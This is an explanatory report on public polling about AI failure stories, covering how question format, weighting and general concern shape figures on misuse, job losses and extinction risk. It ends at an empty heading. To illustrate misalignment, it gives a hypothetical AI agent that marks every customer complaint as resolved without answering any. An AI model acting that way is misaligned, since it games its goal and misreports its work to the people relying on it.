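# Which AI failure stories different publics find credible, and why

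## Four kinds of AI failure story and how belief in them is measured

Polling companies, universities and government statisticians study what non-specialists know about artificial intelligence (AI) and what they hope and fear it will do. They have done much more of this research since programs like ChatGPT reached a mass audience. Some of it concerns failure stories, which are accounts of how AI leads to harm, with a cause, a course of events and victims. The stories people hear range from voice-cloning fraud to human extinction, and someone who believes one may dismiss another.

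Which stories people believe matters for policy. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research group that advises funders and charities, notes that public perception of AI risk may affect which policy proposals are viable, including safety measures (laws, rules or company duties that aim to reduce harm from AI).

Published figures on what sounds like the same fear differ widely. In December 2025, YouGov, a British polling company, found that 75% of UK adults were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. When Rethink Priorities asked British adults in 2024 to write down likely causes of human extinction, about 9% wrote AI. To interpret either figure, readers need to know which story respondents had in mind, which attitude the pollster measured, and what form the question took.

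### Misuse, collapse, dependency and misalignment

Misuse means people deliberately using AI to harm others, as in scams, surveillance, weapons or deepfakes (fabricated video, images or audio of real people). For example, a father answers the phone, hears his daughter crying for help, and wires money to a stranger. The stranger had used AI to clone her voice from videos she posted online, and the software worked as the stranger intended.

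In a collapse story, AI causes the economy or the social order to break down. For example, an accountancy firm in a small city lets half its staff go because software now does the work. A nearby insurer and call centre do the same within a year or two, and people who cannot find other jobs fall behind on the rent and protest in the streets. Nobody in this story has to intend harm. One in five of the UK public thought AI would create civil unrest, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026).

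In dependency stories, people rely on AI so much that they lose skills, relationships or control over decisions, though they are satisfied with it at least for a while. For example, a student has a chatbot write every essay for three years, then starts a first job and cannot draft a one-page memo alone.

Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. For example, a shop manager tells an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) to reduce the number of unresolved complaints, and the agent marks every complaint as resolved without answering any. Misalignment also includes far more extreme stories, in which humans lose control of powerful systems or die out.

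This report sorts the stories into four kinds for convenience. Few surveys do the same, and many of the harms that pollsters ask about fit more than one kind. Misinformation is misuse when a campaign fakes a rival's speech. It looks more like misalignment when a news feed spreads falsehoods because its makers set it to maximise clicks, and if the public stops believing any news, that is a step towards collapse. Concentrated power is also hard to classify, since it could mean a government spying on its critics, a few companies taking most of the national income, or officials handing decisions to software they cannot check.

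Some survey items combine these kinds of story. The *Topline questionnaire* from GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, has a single entry for harmful consequences of AI, whether intended or unintended, so respondents thinking of hackers give the same answer as those thinking of runaway machines. YouGov's list of extinction causes has one entry for "Robots / artificial intelligence" and doesn't specify how they would cause extinction.

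### Five things that polls blur

Credibility is how far a person judges that a failure story could happen or is happening. The closest thing pollsters measure is how likely people think a harm is, which is different from how they feel about it. On 10 September 2026, YouGov (2026) asked Britons fairly directly whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". A person can answer "realistic" without being worried about it.

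Some pollsters ask for a probability instead of a yes or no, but the results are unstable. According to *Public opinion about existential risk*, a review of such surveys, a researcher named Greenberg asked two samples of more than 200 people an identically worded question about the chance of human extinction. Both samples were recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The median answer was 1% in one sample and 0.00001% in the other, which is 100,000 times smaller. Few people have practice in telling tiny probabilities apart, so someone who means "very unlikely" could give almost any small number.

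Even a sound set of estimates can support opposite headlines. In an earlier American survey, Rethink Priorities asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was around 1%, but the median was around 15%, so half the respondents gave that probability or a higher one.

Judged severity is how bad people think a harm would be if it happened. Pollsters seldom measure it separately, and the wording of their questions often determines it without anyone noticing. A question about extinction sets severity at the maximum, while one about a "threat to humanity" lets respondents imagine anything from a bad decade to human extinction.

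Worry is a feeling that depends on how likely and severe a harm seems, how near it seems, and whom it would hit. Someone might reasonably worry more about a scam that could cost them £500 next month than about a catastrophe they consider quite possible in 2090. A person's overall level of worry about AI, called general concern, also raises their answers on every specific risk, so a high figure for one story may be weak evidence of worry about that story in particular.

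Salience is how highly a person ranks an issue among the others they consider important. In June 2026 the UK's official statistics office (ONS, 2026) found that 81% of adults said AI makes it difficult to tell whether news or information is fake, while 78% named the NHS as an important issue facing the country. The ONS asked about the effects of AI and about national issues in separate questions, so the higher figure doesn't show that people consider fake news a more important issue than the NHS.

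Two other surveys come closer to measuring salience. Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and GZERO Media (2026) reported that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. That is high for a technology, but people who chose "AI development" could have had any failure story in mind, or none. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, published in the week of the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, found that only 18% of Britons said they first thought of risks to humanity's survival when AI came up. Half thought first of everyday life, such as jobs and society.

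Willingness to act covers what people would do or give up because of a belief, such as backing a law, changing a vote or paying a higher price. It can differ widely from judged likelihood. In 2022 YouGov found that 16% of Britons considered the bees dying out one of the most likely causes of human extinction, while 72% wanted preparations for it. AI shows a similar gap. In 2016, 5% of Britons picked robots or AI as a likely cause of extinction and 27% wanted the government to prepare for such dangers. By 2023 the share picking AI had risen to about 17%, and YouGov (2023) found 64% in favour of contingency plans. Even these answers are a weak test of willingness to act, because a respondent gives up nothing by wanting the government to have a plan.

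### What the form of the question conceals

On a rating scale, respondents judge each item separately, for instance from "very concerned" to "not at all concerned". The format is quick, it gets an answer from every person on every item, and pollsters can repeat it year after year. But respondents can say they are concerned about everything, and their answers need not fit together. In October 2025 YouGov surveyed 1,770 US adults for Yahoo. Android Central reported that most of them thought AI would destroy humanity one day, and that 61% thought it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence". At least a tenth of the sample must have given both answers, since more than half gave the first and 61% gave the second. The two beliefs are compatible, because an AI that never surpasses human intelligence could still destroy humanity. But it seems more likely that many respondents answered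 each item without picturing a single course of events.

A forced choice makes respondents pick between options instead of rating each one, which can show an order that ratings hide. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival, but they worried much more about people using AI to harm others. A forced choice does not measure strength of feeling, so a respondent who barely leans one way counts the same as one who is certain.

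Results also depend heavily on the answer options. YouGov (2022) asked 1,747 British adults whether human extinction, if it happened, would more likely result from technology or from an environmental cause. Of these, 27% chose technology, 51% chose an environmental cause, and 22% were unsure. Because the question was conditional, people who thought extinction almost impossible could still choose an answer. The examples of technology were AI and nuclear weapons, so we can't tell how many of the 27% had AI in mind.

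Pick-three lists are a looser kind of forced choice. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents saw eleven named threats and could select up to three as "the most likely to cause human extinction". A low share for AI might mean that people find the story incredible, or only that they find three others more credible. The limit of three can also distort comparisons between groups. Democrats chose climate change far more often than Republicans did (56% against 12%) and chose AI slightly less often (12% against 18%). The difference on AI is within sampling error for groups of this size. Even a real difference could arise because Republicans who passed over climate change had another choice available for AI. Rethink Priorities raised this possibility about voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, who seldom named climate change and seemed the most inclined to name AI.

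An open question lists no options, so people answer in their own words. This shows which risks come to mind unprompted, and people can't pick a risk they only learned of from the pollster's list. But it misses risks they would have called plausible if someone had mentioned them, and perhaps also those they feel silly writing down.

Researchers then have to sort the answers, and their sorting rules affect the result. Rethink Priorities had a language model assign each response to one of twenty categories, and staff checked its work. "Robots" counted as AI, but "technology" by itself did not. The ranking can also depend on whether researchers count mentions or people. In May 2026 YouGov published an analysis of open-ended interviews conducted in the UK by an automated interviewer. Misuse and online harms came up fewer times in total than ethics, fairness and social impact, but more people mentioned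 them (32% against 26%).

### MaxDiff, with a worked example

MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling, is a survey method in which people repeatedly pick the best and worst item from small sets. In research on fears, "best" usually becomes "most worrying" and "worst" becomes "least worrying". Respondents find this easier than putting a long list in order, and they cannot declare everything equally alarming. The simplest score for an item is

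score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) ÷ times shown

The score runs from +1, for an item that people chose as most worrying every time they saw it, to −1, for one they always chose as least worrying.

Suppose a pollster asks 100 people about four stories: voice-cloning scams, mass unemployment, dependence on chatbots, and an AI that escapes human control. All 100 rate every story "somewhat" or "very" worrying, so each story scores 100%. The pollster then shows each person all four possible sets of three stories, so each story appears 300 times. Eighty people rank the stories in the order listed above, with scams the most worrying, and the other 20 rank them in the reverse order.

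| Story (invented data) | Rated worrying | Times shown | Chosen most worrying | Chosen least worrying | MaxDiff score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-cloning scams | 100% | 300 | 240 | 60 | +0.6 |
| Mass unemployment | 100% | 300 | 80 | 20 | +0.2 |
| Dependence on chatbots | 100% | 300 | 20 | 80 | −0.2 |
| AI escaping control | 100% | 300 | 60 | 240 | −0.6 |

The escape story scores (60 − 240) ÷ 300 = −0.6, which puts it last by a wide margin even though every respondent finds it worrying. The same data would therefore support both a campaigner's claim that 100% of the public worries about AI escaping control and a sceptic's claim that the public ranks this story last.

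MaxDiff does not measure how worried people are overall. When every story appears equally often, the scores add up to zero whatever people feel, so 100 people who found all four stories faintly ridiculous but ranked them the same way would produce an identical table. A story's score also depends on the other items in the list. The escape story's score would probably rise in a list with asteroid strikes and zombie attacks. An average score can also hide disagreement. In the example, a fifth of the sample considers the escape story the most worrying of all, but only the column of "most worrying" choices gives any hint of this.

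### Who answers

Most of the surveys above used opt-in online panels, which people volunteer to join. The polling company selects members who together resemble the population, then weights their answers, counting some people more and others less until the sample matches the country on traits such as age, education and past vote. Rethink Priorities found its British respondents on Prolific, a site where people also sign up to take part in research.

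Uneven weights make a survey's estimates less precise. In the American survey of August 2025, YouGov gave its 1,128 respondents weights from 0.052 to 5.115, so the most heavily weighted person counted nearly a hundred times as much as the least. The weights had a standard deviation of 0.851 around a mean of one, which multiplies the variance of an estimate by about 1 + 0.851², or 1.72. The sample was therefore roughly as informative as 650 equally weighted people, and its margin of error was 3.8 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for a simple random sample of the same size.

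That margin of error accounts only for chance. Weighting corrects for traits the pollster has measured, but people who volunteer for online surveys may still differ from others of the same age, education and politics. This is a problem for polls about AI because ease with computers could affect both who joins a panel and what they think of the technology.

Probability samples reduce the problem by selecting people at random. Pew Research Center (2025) recruits its American panel by randomly sampling residential addresses, which gives nearly all US adults a chance of selection, and lets members answer online or by telephone with a live interviewer. This supports firmer conclusions about the whole population, particularly about people who are rarely online. Some people still decline Pew's invitation, and random sampling doesn't correct for a badly worded question. Wording matters more than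 sampling when question formats are compared, because the gap between 75% and 9% is far larger than most errors caused by the choice of panel.

In a focus group, a moderator talks with a handful of people for an hour or two and can learn things a survey misses, such as whether "AI takes over" makes someone think of a film, a boss or a missile system, and which detail makes a story stop sounding plausible to them. Focus groups can't show how common a view is, because they include too few people, the participants aren't randomly selected, and one confident speaker can sway the others.

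### From 75% to 9%

With those cautions in place, the figures on AI and human survival can stand side by side.

| Format | Sample and date | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | YouGov: 1,287 UK adults online, 4 December 2025 | How concerned they were that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity | 75% concerned (29% very, 45% somewhat; the parts differ from the total through rounding) |
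| List, up to three choices | YouGov: 1,128 US adult citizens online, 14–16 August 2025 | The most likely causes of human extinction | 16% chose robots or AI |
| Open question, three answers | Rethink Priorities: 1,452 adults in Great Britain on Prolific, 31 July–2 August 2024 | Three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years" | About 9% named AI or robots |

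The share of people who put AI among their choices ranged from 9% to 16% across the Western countries in YouGov's international survey of August 2025, so the American 16% is at the top of the range. All these figures are from before the autumn of 2026, and the headline of YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* (September 2026) suggests that the 75% may now be too low.

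The drop from 75% to 16% should not all be attributed to format. The rating question asked about a threat to humanity, which need not mean extinction, and it measured worry, whereas the list measured relative likelihood. A 2023 YouGov poll used a rating question that did specify extinction. It asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth, and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. The combined 46% is well below 75%, although the country and year also differ, and nearly three times the 16% who chose AI from the list in 2025. In YouGov's follow-up poll, at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more Americans than AI did, which is how a risk that worries almost half the population can rank low when people pick only three.

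The same list included a zombie apocalypse, which 3% chose, and an alien invasion, which 2% chose. Those figures roughly indicate how many people were joking or clicking carelessly, and they are too low to explain the 16% who chose AI. About as many people chose volcanoes and tsunamis (15%), and far more chose nuclear war (55%).

The effect of moving from a list to an open question is easier to examine because Britons have been asked both ways. About 17% picked AI from YouGov's list in 2023, and about 9% named it in Rethink Priorities' open question a year later. Climate change rose from 38% on the list to 58% in the open answers. Rethink Priorities noted that nearly all its respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's seem mostly to have picked two. That difference alone should have raised every share in the open question, but AI's share still fell. Rethink Priorities offers two explanations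 and calls both speculative. People may not think of extinction by AI until someone mentions it, and then find it plausible. Or they may already think of it but not say so for fear of looking silly, a fear that goes away once a pollster lists it as an option. The difference matters for measuring credibility because only in the second case did people already hold the belief, but the data cannot show which explanation is right. The low figure itself looks fairly reliable, since the Existential Risk Observatory used a similar open question and found that about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI.

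These comparisons all mix differences in question format with differences in date, country or panel. A Rethink Priorities poll on 14 April 2023 avoided this problem by asking the same 2,444 US adults several kinds of question in one sitting, so the spread between their answers can only come from the questions. About 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years, but only 4% chose it as the single most likely cause of extinction, and 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their everyday lives.

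## Why Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting alone

On 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll published answers to two questions that seem to conflict. On the question about human survival, 73% were concerned, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The other question asked American adults whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming it. Humans were the greater concern for 52% and AI agents for 33%. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that they expected no harm to humanity.

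The two results are compatible, and many people must have given both answers. In the sample, 73% were concerned about human survival and 52% were more concerned about human users than about agents. These add up to 125%, so at least 25% of the sample gave both answers, which is nearly half of those who chose human users. If the two answers were unrelated, the overlap would be 38%.

The survival question also doesn't specify how AI would threaten anyone, so the 73% includes people who were thinking of misuse and is not the share of Americans who believe in misalignment.

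A gap of 19 points is far larger than the sampling error in a national poll of ordinary size. Quinnipiac University pays for its own polls, so no AI company or campaign group sponsored the questions. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) weighted the adults in its July survey to census figures for region, gender, age, education and race, and also to party identification and the 2024 presidential result. The September poll followed what Quinnipiac called recent warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised the 33%, but a single poll can't show by how much.

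CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published twelve days earlier, reports the same order. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to do harm. A majority held each worry, so many respondents must have held both, and the order does not depend on making people choose between them.

### Sixteen concerns in order

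Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes studies and tools on reasoning, produced a more detailed ranking. Its researchers searched the internet for worries people had expressed about AI and condensed them into a list of sixteen (Travis M., *Study Report*). In October 2025 they recruited 403 people in the United States through Positly, an online platform for finding research participants. Each participant rated the sixteen concerns one at a time, in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned").

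The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups. The first group, of 200 people, read a one-sentence definition of each concern. The second, of 203, read the same definition followed by a longer description with examples. For scams, the second group read about voice-cloning fraud. For superintelligence, they read about a billion cooperating copies of an AI smarter than any human, and were warned that such a system could end all life on earth if it went wrong.

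The table lists the concerns from highest to lowest average rating. The two right-hand columns are a rough classification added here for comparison and are not part of the study.

| Rank | Concern | Who or what causes the harm | Under way by October 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation, including deepfakes | People using AI | Yes |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation of individuals | People using AI | Yes |
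| 3 | Authoritarian control | Governments and other powerful bodies | In some countries |
| 4 | Elimination of jobs | Employers, without malice | In some occupations |
| 5 | Concentration of power | Companies, governments, individuals | Partly |
| 6 | "Slaughterbots" (autonomous weapons) | Armed forces and their weapons | Early forms, in Ukraine |
| 7 | Ceding more and more control to AIs | Nobody in particular | Partly |
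| 8 | Ideological bias | Developers, on purpose or by accident | Yes |
| 9 | Plagiarism of human work | AI companies and users | Yes |
| 10 | Bias and discrimination | Biased data and careless design | Yes |
| 11 | Inequality | Owners of AI, without malice | Partly |
| 12 | People using AI secretly | Students, artists, job applicants | Yes |
| 13 | Superintelligence | The AI, or whoever controls it | No |
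| 14 | Low-quality AI content | People seeking clicks | Yes |
| 15 | Relationships with AIs | Companies, or nobody in particular | Yes |
| 16 | Suffering of AIs themselves | People running AI systems | Unknown |

Misuse stories took the top three places. Their averages were clearly higher than those of the bottom twelve concerns, and only job losses, in fourth place, had a margin of error that overlapped with theirs. Further down, many neighbouring concerns had overlapping margins, so another sample might well rank superintelligence eleventh or fifteenth, but would be unlikely to rank it first.

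Even the low-ranked stories worried people. Every concern except AI suffering averaged more than 2 on the scale, which the study labelled "somewhat concerned".

Ceding control ranked seventh, six places above superintelligence, although humans lose control in both stories. In the ceding-control story, people hand over decisions a few at a time, as they already do when software chooses which advertisements to run or which video comes next, and the AI needs no aims of its own. The study defines superintelligence as an AI that outthinks humans in every domain and gains the power to shape civilisation. Results in the middle of the table overlap so much that the six-place gap may exaggerate the difference. Still, participants did not reject every story in which machines end up in charge.

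The definitions probably lowered participants' concern about superintelligence. The study described it as a "hypothetical scenario" in which an AI might use its power "potentially in ways harmful to humanity". Participants therefore had to decide whether superintelligence would arrive and whether it would turn out badly, whereas scams are harmful by definition and they only had to decide how much they minded them. The definition of scams was also broad, covering personalised marketing emails as well as voice cloning.

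Quinnipiac's question is fairer in this respect because both options specify harm to humanity. Misuse still ranked higher, so the wording of the Clearer Thinking definitions cannot fully explain why people worry more about misuse than about AI acting alone.

Average concern across the sixteen items was 0.14 points higher in the group that read the longer descriptions, which was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that extra detail does not meaningfully raise concern. That is a little strong for a study of this size. Two groups of about 200 have to differ by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation to reach significance, so the study could easily miss a small effect. The result also averages over all sixteen concerns, so the longer descriptions might have raised concern about superintelligence but not about plagiarism.

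### How general concern affects a ranking

People in the study who were very worried about one item tended to be worried about the rest. The correlations between pairs of concerns were all positive and averaged 0.48, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The researchers then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying traits that could explain why the answers were correlated. One factor accounted for about half of the variance in all the answers.

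The two figures are nearly the same finding. If each of the sixteen concerns correlated with every other at exactly 0.48, the largest factor's share of the variance would be

(1 + 15 × 0.48) ÷ 16 = 0.51

The natural interpretation is that the factor represents general concern about AI. In a simple model, each rating of a specific concern is the sum of three parts: the average rating for that concern, the respondent's general concern about AI, and whatever is particular to that respondent's rating of it. The third part includes real opinions about the specific concern, but also carelessness and chance.

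In this model, general concern doesn't change the order of the sixteen averages. The same 403 people rated every item, so an anxious participant who rates scams a point higher also rates superintelligence about a point higher. This makes the ranking more trustworthy than any one average.

General concern about AI is more likely to distort comparisons between groups or dates. Women in the study had slightly higher overall concern than men, so a pollster who asked only about autonomous weapons would find women more worried and might look for an explanation specific to weapons. In October 2026, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported that majorities saw risks in AI and fewer people saw benefits. If general concern grows over time, worry about every specific story will rise, including stories that have become no more believable.

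Some of the common factor may have little to do with AI. All sixteen questions used the same scale and ran in the same direction, and some people favour the high end of any scale. A few questions about unrelated dangers, such as floods or burglary, would have shown how much of the factor came from this habit.

The correlations also help to explain how a modest difference in worry can produce a wide gap in a forced choice. Among Quinnipiac's respondents who picked a side, 61% picked humans and 39% picked agents. Suppose that worry about each follows a bell curve and that the two correlate at 0.48, like the average pair in the Clearer Thinking data. A difference of only about 0.3 standard deviations between the two averages would then produce the 61–39 split, which might be a third of a point on a five-point scale. Americans lean towards seeing misuse as the greater danger, but the typical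 American may not see much difference between the two.

### Slovic's theory predicts a different order

The best-known theory of why some dangers frighten people more than others comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic. His *Perception of Risk* (1987) summarised a decade of studies in which he and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as whether the danger was new, whether people took it on voluntarily, and whether it could kill many people at once. Factor analysis showed that most of these qualities fell into two groups.

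Slovic called the first group dread. A hazard scores high on dread if people feel they cannot control it, if it could kill many people, and if those who bear the risk are not those who benefit. The second group covers how unknown a hazard is, which depends on whether it is new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science, and slow to cause harm. Dread better predicted how risky people judged a hazard to be and how strictly they wanted government to regulate it. Nuclear power scored high on both dimensions. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked it the riskiest of thirty activities and technologies, while a group of experts ranked it twentieth.

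Misinformation and scams took the first two places on the Clearer Thinking list, and superintelligence came thirteenth. On a plain reading of the theory, superintelligence should have come first, because it could kill everyone, nobody outside a few companies has any say over it, and it is new, unobservable and poorly understood. Misinformation and scams should have come well down the list, since ordinary people encounter them and they seldom kill.

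Dread seems to predict the ranking of harms already in the news reasonably well, but not the ranking of hypothetical ones. Authoritarian control and autonomous weapons, which are involuntary and hard for any individual to resist, ranked third and sixth. Low-quality content and relationships with chatbots, which people can usually avoid by closing the page or declining the relationship, ranked fourteenth and fifteenth.

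That failure makes sense given what Slovic studied. Nobody who rated nuclear power or pesticides in the 1970s doubted that they existed, so the theory didn't need to account for whether people found a hazard credible. A person can consider superintelligence the most dreadful item on the list and still give it a moderate score because they doubt that anyone will build it. The study measured only concern, so its data cannot show how many participants reasoned this way.

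Comparing people instead of hazards gives no more support for unfamiliarity as an explanation. In the Clearer Thinking study, people who said they knew a lot about AI were about as concerned as people who said they knew little (the correlation was −0.06). A YouGov survey of 2,177 US adult citizens in early 2026 asked about technology in general. Among those who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of the whole sample. Both results count against the idea that fear of advanced AI is mainly a fear of the unknown that would fade as people learned more. They don't refute Slovic, who was describing qualities of hazards, not of the people judging them.

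### Experience, culprits and news

Personal experience may well add to Americans' worry about AI scams, but it cannot account for the top three concerns together. Someone who has answered a call from a cloned voice or believed a fake video already knows that misuse is real. The traits in the Clearer Thinking analysis did not include whether participants had encountered a scam or a deepfake, so the study can test this explanation only indirectly. If experience drove the ranking, the things people encounter most often should be near the top. Yet low-quality AI content, which almost anyone who searches the web has seen, ranked fourteenth. Authoritarian control ranked third, although few Americans have experienced anything like the study's own example, in which facial recognition picked a man out of a stadium crowd in China and led to his arrest. Experience also explains little about the Quinnipiac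 result, because that question concerned harm to humanity and a fraudulent phone call harms one family.

The top three all involve human culprits with motives everybody understands, such as thieves who want money and regimes that want obedience. Listeners who already accept this only have to believe that AI gives such people a better tool. To believe a story about an AI acting alone, they must also believe in a new kind of culprit. Americans also distrust some of the people involved. In YouGov's survey, 22% trusted politicians and 28% trusted foreign governments to use technology responsibly, the two lowest figures among fourteen options. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

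However, a culprit with a plain motive is not enough to put a story near the top. Concern about students handing in essays written by a chatbot came twelfth, and concern about people flooding the web with junk for clicks came fourteenth. Job losses and the gradual handover of control, which have no culprit, came fourth and seventh.

Another possible explanation is that people worry most about what they believe is already happening. This would explain why they worry more about misuse than about superintelligence, and perhaps why the same pattern appears when they are asked about technology in general. In the YouGov survey, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about its effect on privacy and 76% about government surveillance, roughly twice the share concerned about human extinction. People with experience working in the industry gave similar answers. Superintelligence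 is unlikely to worry people less mainly because they doubt it is possible, since 19% of Americans thought a technology was already more intelligent than people and another 46% thought this was likely to happen eventually.

Chatbot relationships, plagiarism and low-quality content are again exceptions. All three were well under way in October 2025, but none reached the top eight concerns. They seem less serious than the concerns that did.

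The two conditions together fit the ranking better than either does alone. The six highest-ranked concerns are all serious harms of which people could already have seen at least early examples. Among the lower-ranked concerns, superintelligence and AI suffering are serious but hypothetical, while junk content and secret use of chatbots are real but comparatively mild. Discrimination and inequality don't fit this explanation well, because both are serious and have present-day examples, yet they ranked tenth and eleventh. They were also the only two concerns that conservatives rated lower than progressives did, which may have pulled their averages down a little, though the correlations (−0.16 and −0.22) are too weak to explain much.

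Anyone can fit an explanation to sixteen items after seeing their order, so this one needs a test on new data. The Quinnipiac question partly tests it by keeping the harm roughly constant and changing who causes it, and misuse by humans was still the greater worry. But human misuse was also more familiar from the news, so respondents may have been reacting to the culprit, the evidence, or both. A better experiment would describe a single event, such as a three-day failure of a regional power grid, and randomly vary whether a criminal or an AI agent caused it and whether it happened last year or might happen in 2040. If people worried more about the criminal even when the failure had already happened, the culprit would matter in its own right. If that difference disappeared for past failures, the greater worry about misuse would look more like a judgement about evidence, and it could shrink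 as people heard of more cases in which AI agents had done damage.

Correlations with personal traits suggest that concern about AI acting independently also depends on something other than evidence. Participants who described themselves as more spiritual were more concerned about superintelligence, autonomous weapons, relationships with AIs and AI suffering, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.25. No trait in the study had a correlation above 0.15 with concern about misinformation, scams or authoritarian control. Americans with quite different outlooks seem to worry about those three risks about equally, which helps them rank highest in average concern.

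### What experts put first

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reports 272 experts' estimates of how severe the harm from each of 24 risks would be over the five years to 2030, on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. The experts included academics, government officials, staff of AI safety institutes and risk managers at large companies. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give their estimates, see how the rest of the panel answered, and can then revise.

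The five risks with the most severe expected harm were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (companies or countries racing each other), weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. AI systems pursuing unintended goals, which MIT mentions among the emerging risks, was not in the top five. In that limited sense the experts resemble the public. But dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, are a threat whether a malicious person or a misaligned system uses them, so the list does not divide neatly into misuse and misalignment.

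The agreement about false information is also weaker than it looks, because the definitions differ. MIT's false information category covers AI systems that spread falsehoods inadvertently, with organised disinformation in a separate entry alongside surveillance. The Clearer Thinking definition emphasised deepfakes and swarms of fake accounts, and its longer description was mostly about state propaganda.

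The clearest difference is over fraud and scams, which came second among the American participants' concerns but outside the experts' top five. But the two groups were answering different questions. The experts estimated harm to the world, and they defined a catastrophe as something like a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms. The participants said only how concerned they were, so they may not disagree with the experts about which risks could do the most damage.

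The experts were also worried about the risks lower on their list. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within the five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. Even with practical, cost-effective precautions, they put the chance above 5% for every risk.

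## Who expects AI to cause mass unemployment and social breakdown

The Clearer Thinking study covered sixteen concerns, and the elimination of jobs ranked highest among those that don't require a malicious actor. Someone can expect AI to eliminate jobs without accepting the rest of a collapse story. For collapse to follow, the people who lose their jobs must also fail to find others that pay as well, and enough households must lose income to cause a deep recession or unrest.

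King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) measured belief in most of these steps. In the second half of April 2026, the polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 members of the UK public aged 16 and over, 1,002 people aged 16 to 29, 1,000 university students, and 506 senior decision-makers in businesses with at least eleven staff.

| Answer | Public | Aged 16–29 | Students | Employers |
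|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI | 69% | 69% | 68% | 63% |
| AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates, leading to widespread unemployment | 57% | 56% | 55% | 37% |
| AI will leave young people with less financial security than their parents' generation | 34% | 31% | 31% | – |
| If AI causes widespread job losses, the consequences will be worse than a normal recession | 50% | 50% | 56% | 39% |
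| AI will eliminate jobs so fast that it causes civil unrest | 22% | 28% | 34% | 10% |

The first row measures worry, and the others measure expectations. At least 12% of the public were worried about the economic impact of job losses but did not say that widespread unemployment was coming.

Only the row on financial security is about income, and it covers only young people. In the same set of questions, 45% of the public thought AI would make young people worse off in finding and keeping a job. At least a tenth of the public therefore expected AI to hurt young people's job prospects but did not expect it to hurt their finances.

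For the recession figure, Opinium asked people to suppose that AI had already caused widespread job losses, so those who thought this would never happen could still answer "worse". King's College London left this condition out of the summary at the top of its press release, which made it sound as if half the public expected an unusually bad recession. The share who expected both widespread unemployment and such a recession could be anywhere from 7% to 50%. It would be about 29% if the two answers were unrelated, but is probably higher because people who are pessimistic on one question tend to be pessimistic on the other.

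Employers are less alarmed than everyone else, but many still expect job losses. On the unrest question, 54% of employers thought AI would eliminate jobs, almost the same as the public's 53%. This included 10% who thought it would happen fast enough to cause unrest and 44% who thought it would happen more slowly. Among those who expected job losses, about two in five members of the public foresaw unrest, compared with half of the students and fewer than one in five employers.

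Students look like the gloomiest group partly because they were more willing to give an opinion. When asked about unrest, 31% of the public said they didn't know, compared with 10% of students. Among those who gave an opinion, 37% of students and 32% of the public expected unrest, a much smaller gap than in the table. For unemployment the order reverses, with 63% of students and 77% of the public expecting it.

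### Rising worry among young Americans

In American polls, too, most people expect job losses. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and whether AI would lead to more or fewer U.S. jobs over the next 20 years.

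| Age | More concerned than excited: 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 | AI will lead to fewer jobs: 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 59% | 58% | 63% |
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 51% | 52% | 64% | 71% |

Overall concern about AI was the same in 2026 as in 2023 only because a 13-point rise among adults under 30 offset a 12-point fall among those aged 50 to 64. The share of young adults who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026.

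The 50-to-64 group also shows that expecting job losses does not just reflect general concern about AI. Between 2024 and 2026, the group's concern fell by nine points, while the share expecting fewer jobs rose by three. That rise is small enough to be chance, but the expectation of job losses clearly did not fall along with concern.

Pew's 71% is higher than the 57% in the UK partly because Pew asked about a milder outcome. A respondent who expects slightly fewer jobs by 2046 would agree with Pew's statement but might well reject one about widespread unemployment.

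### Why so many people expect job losses

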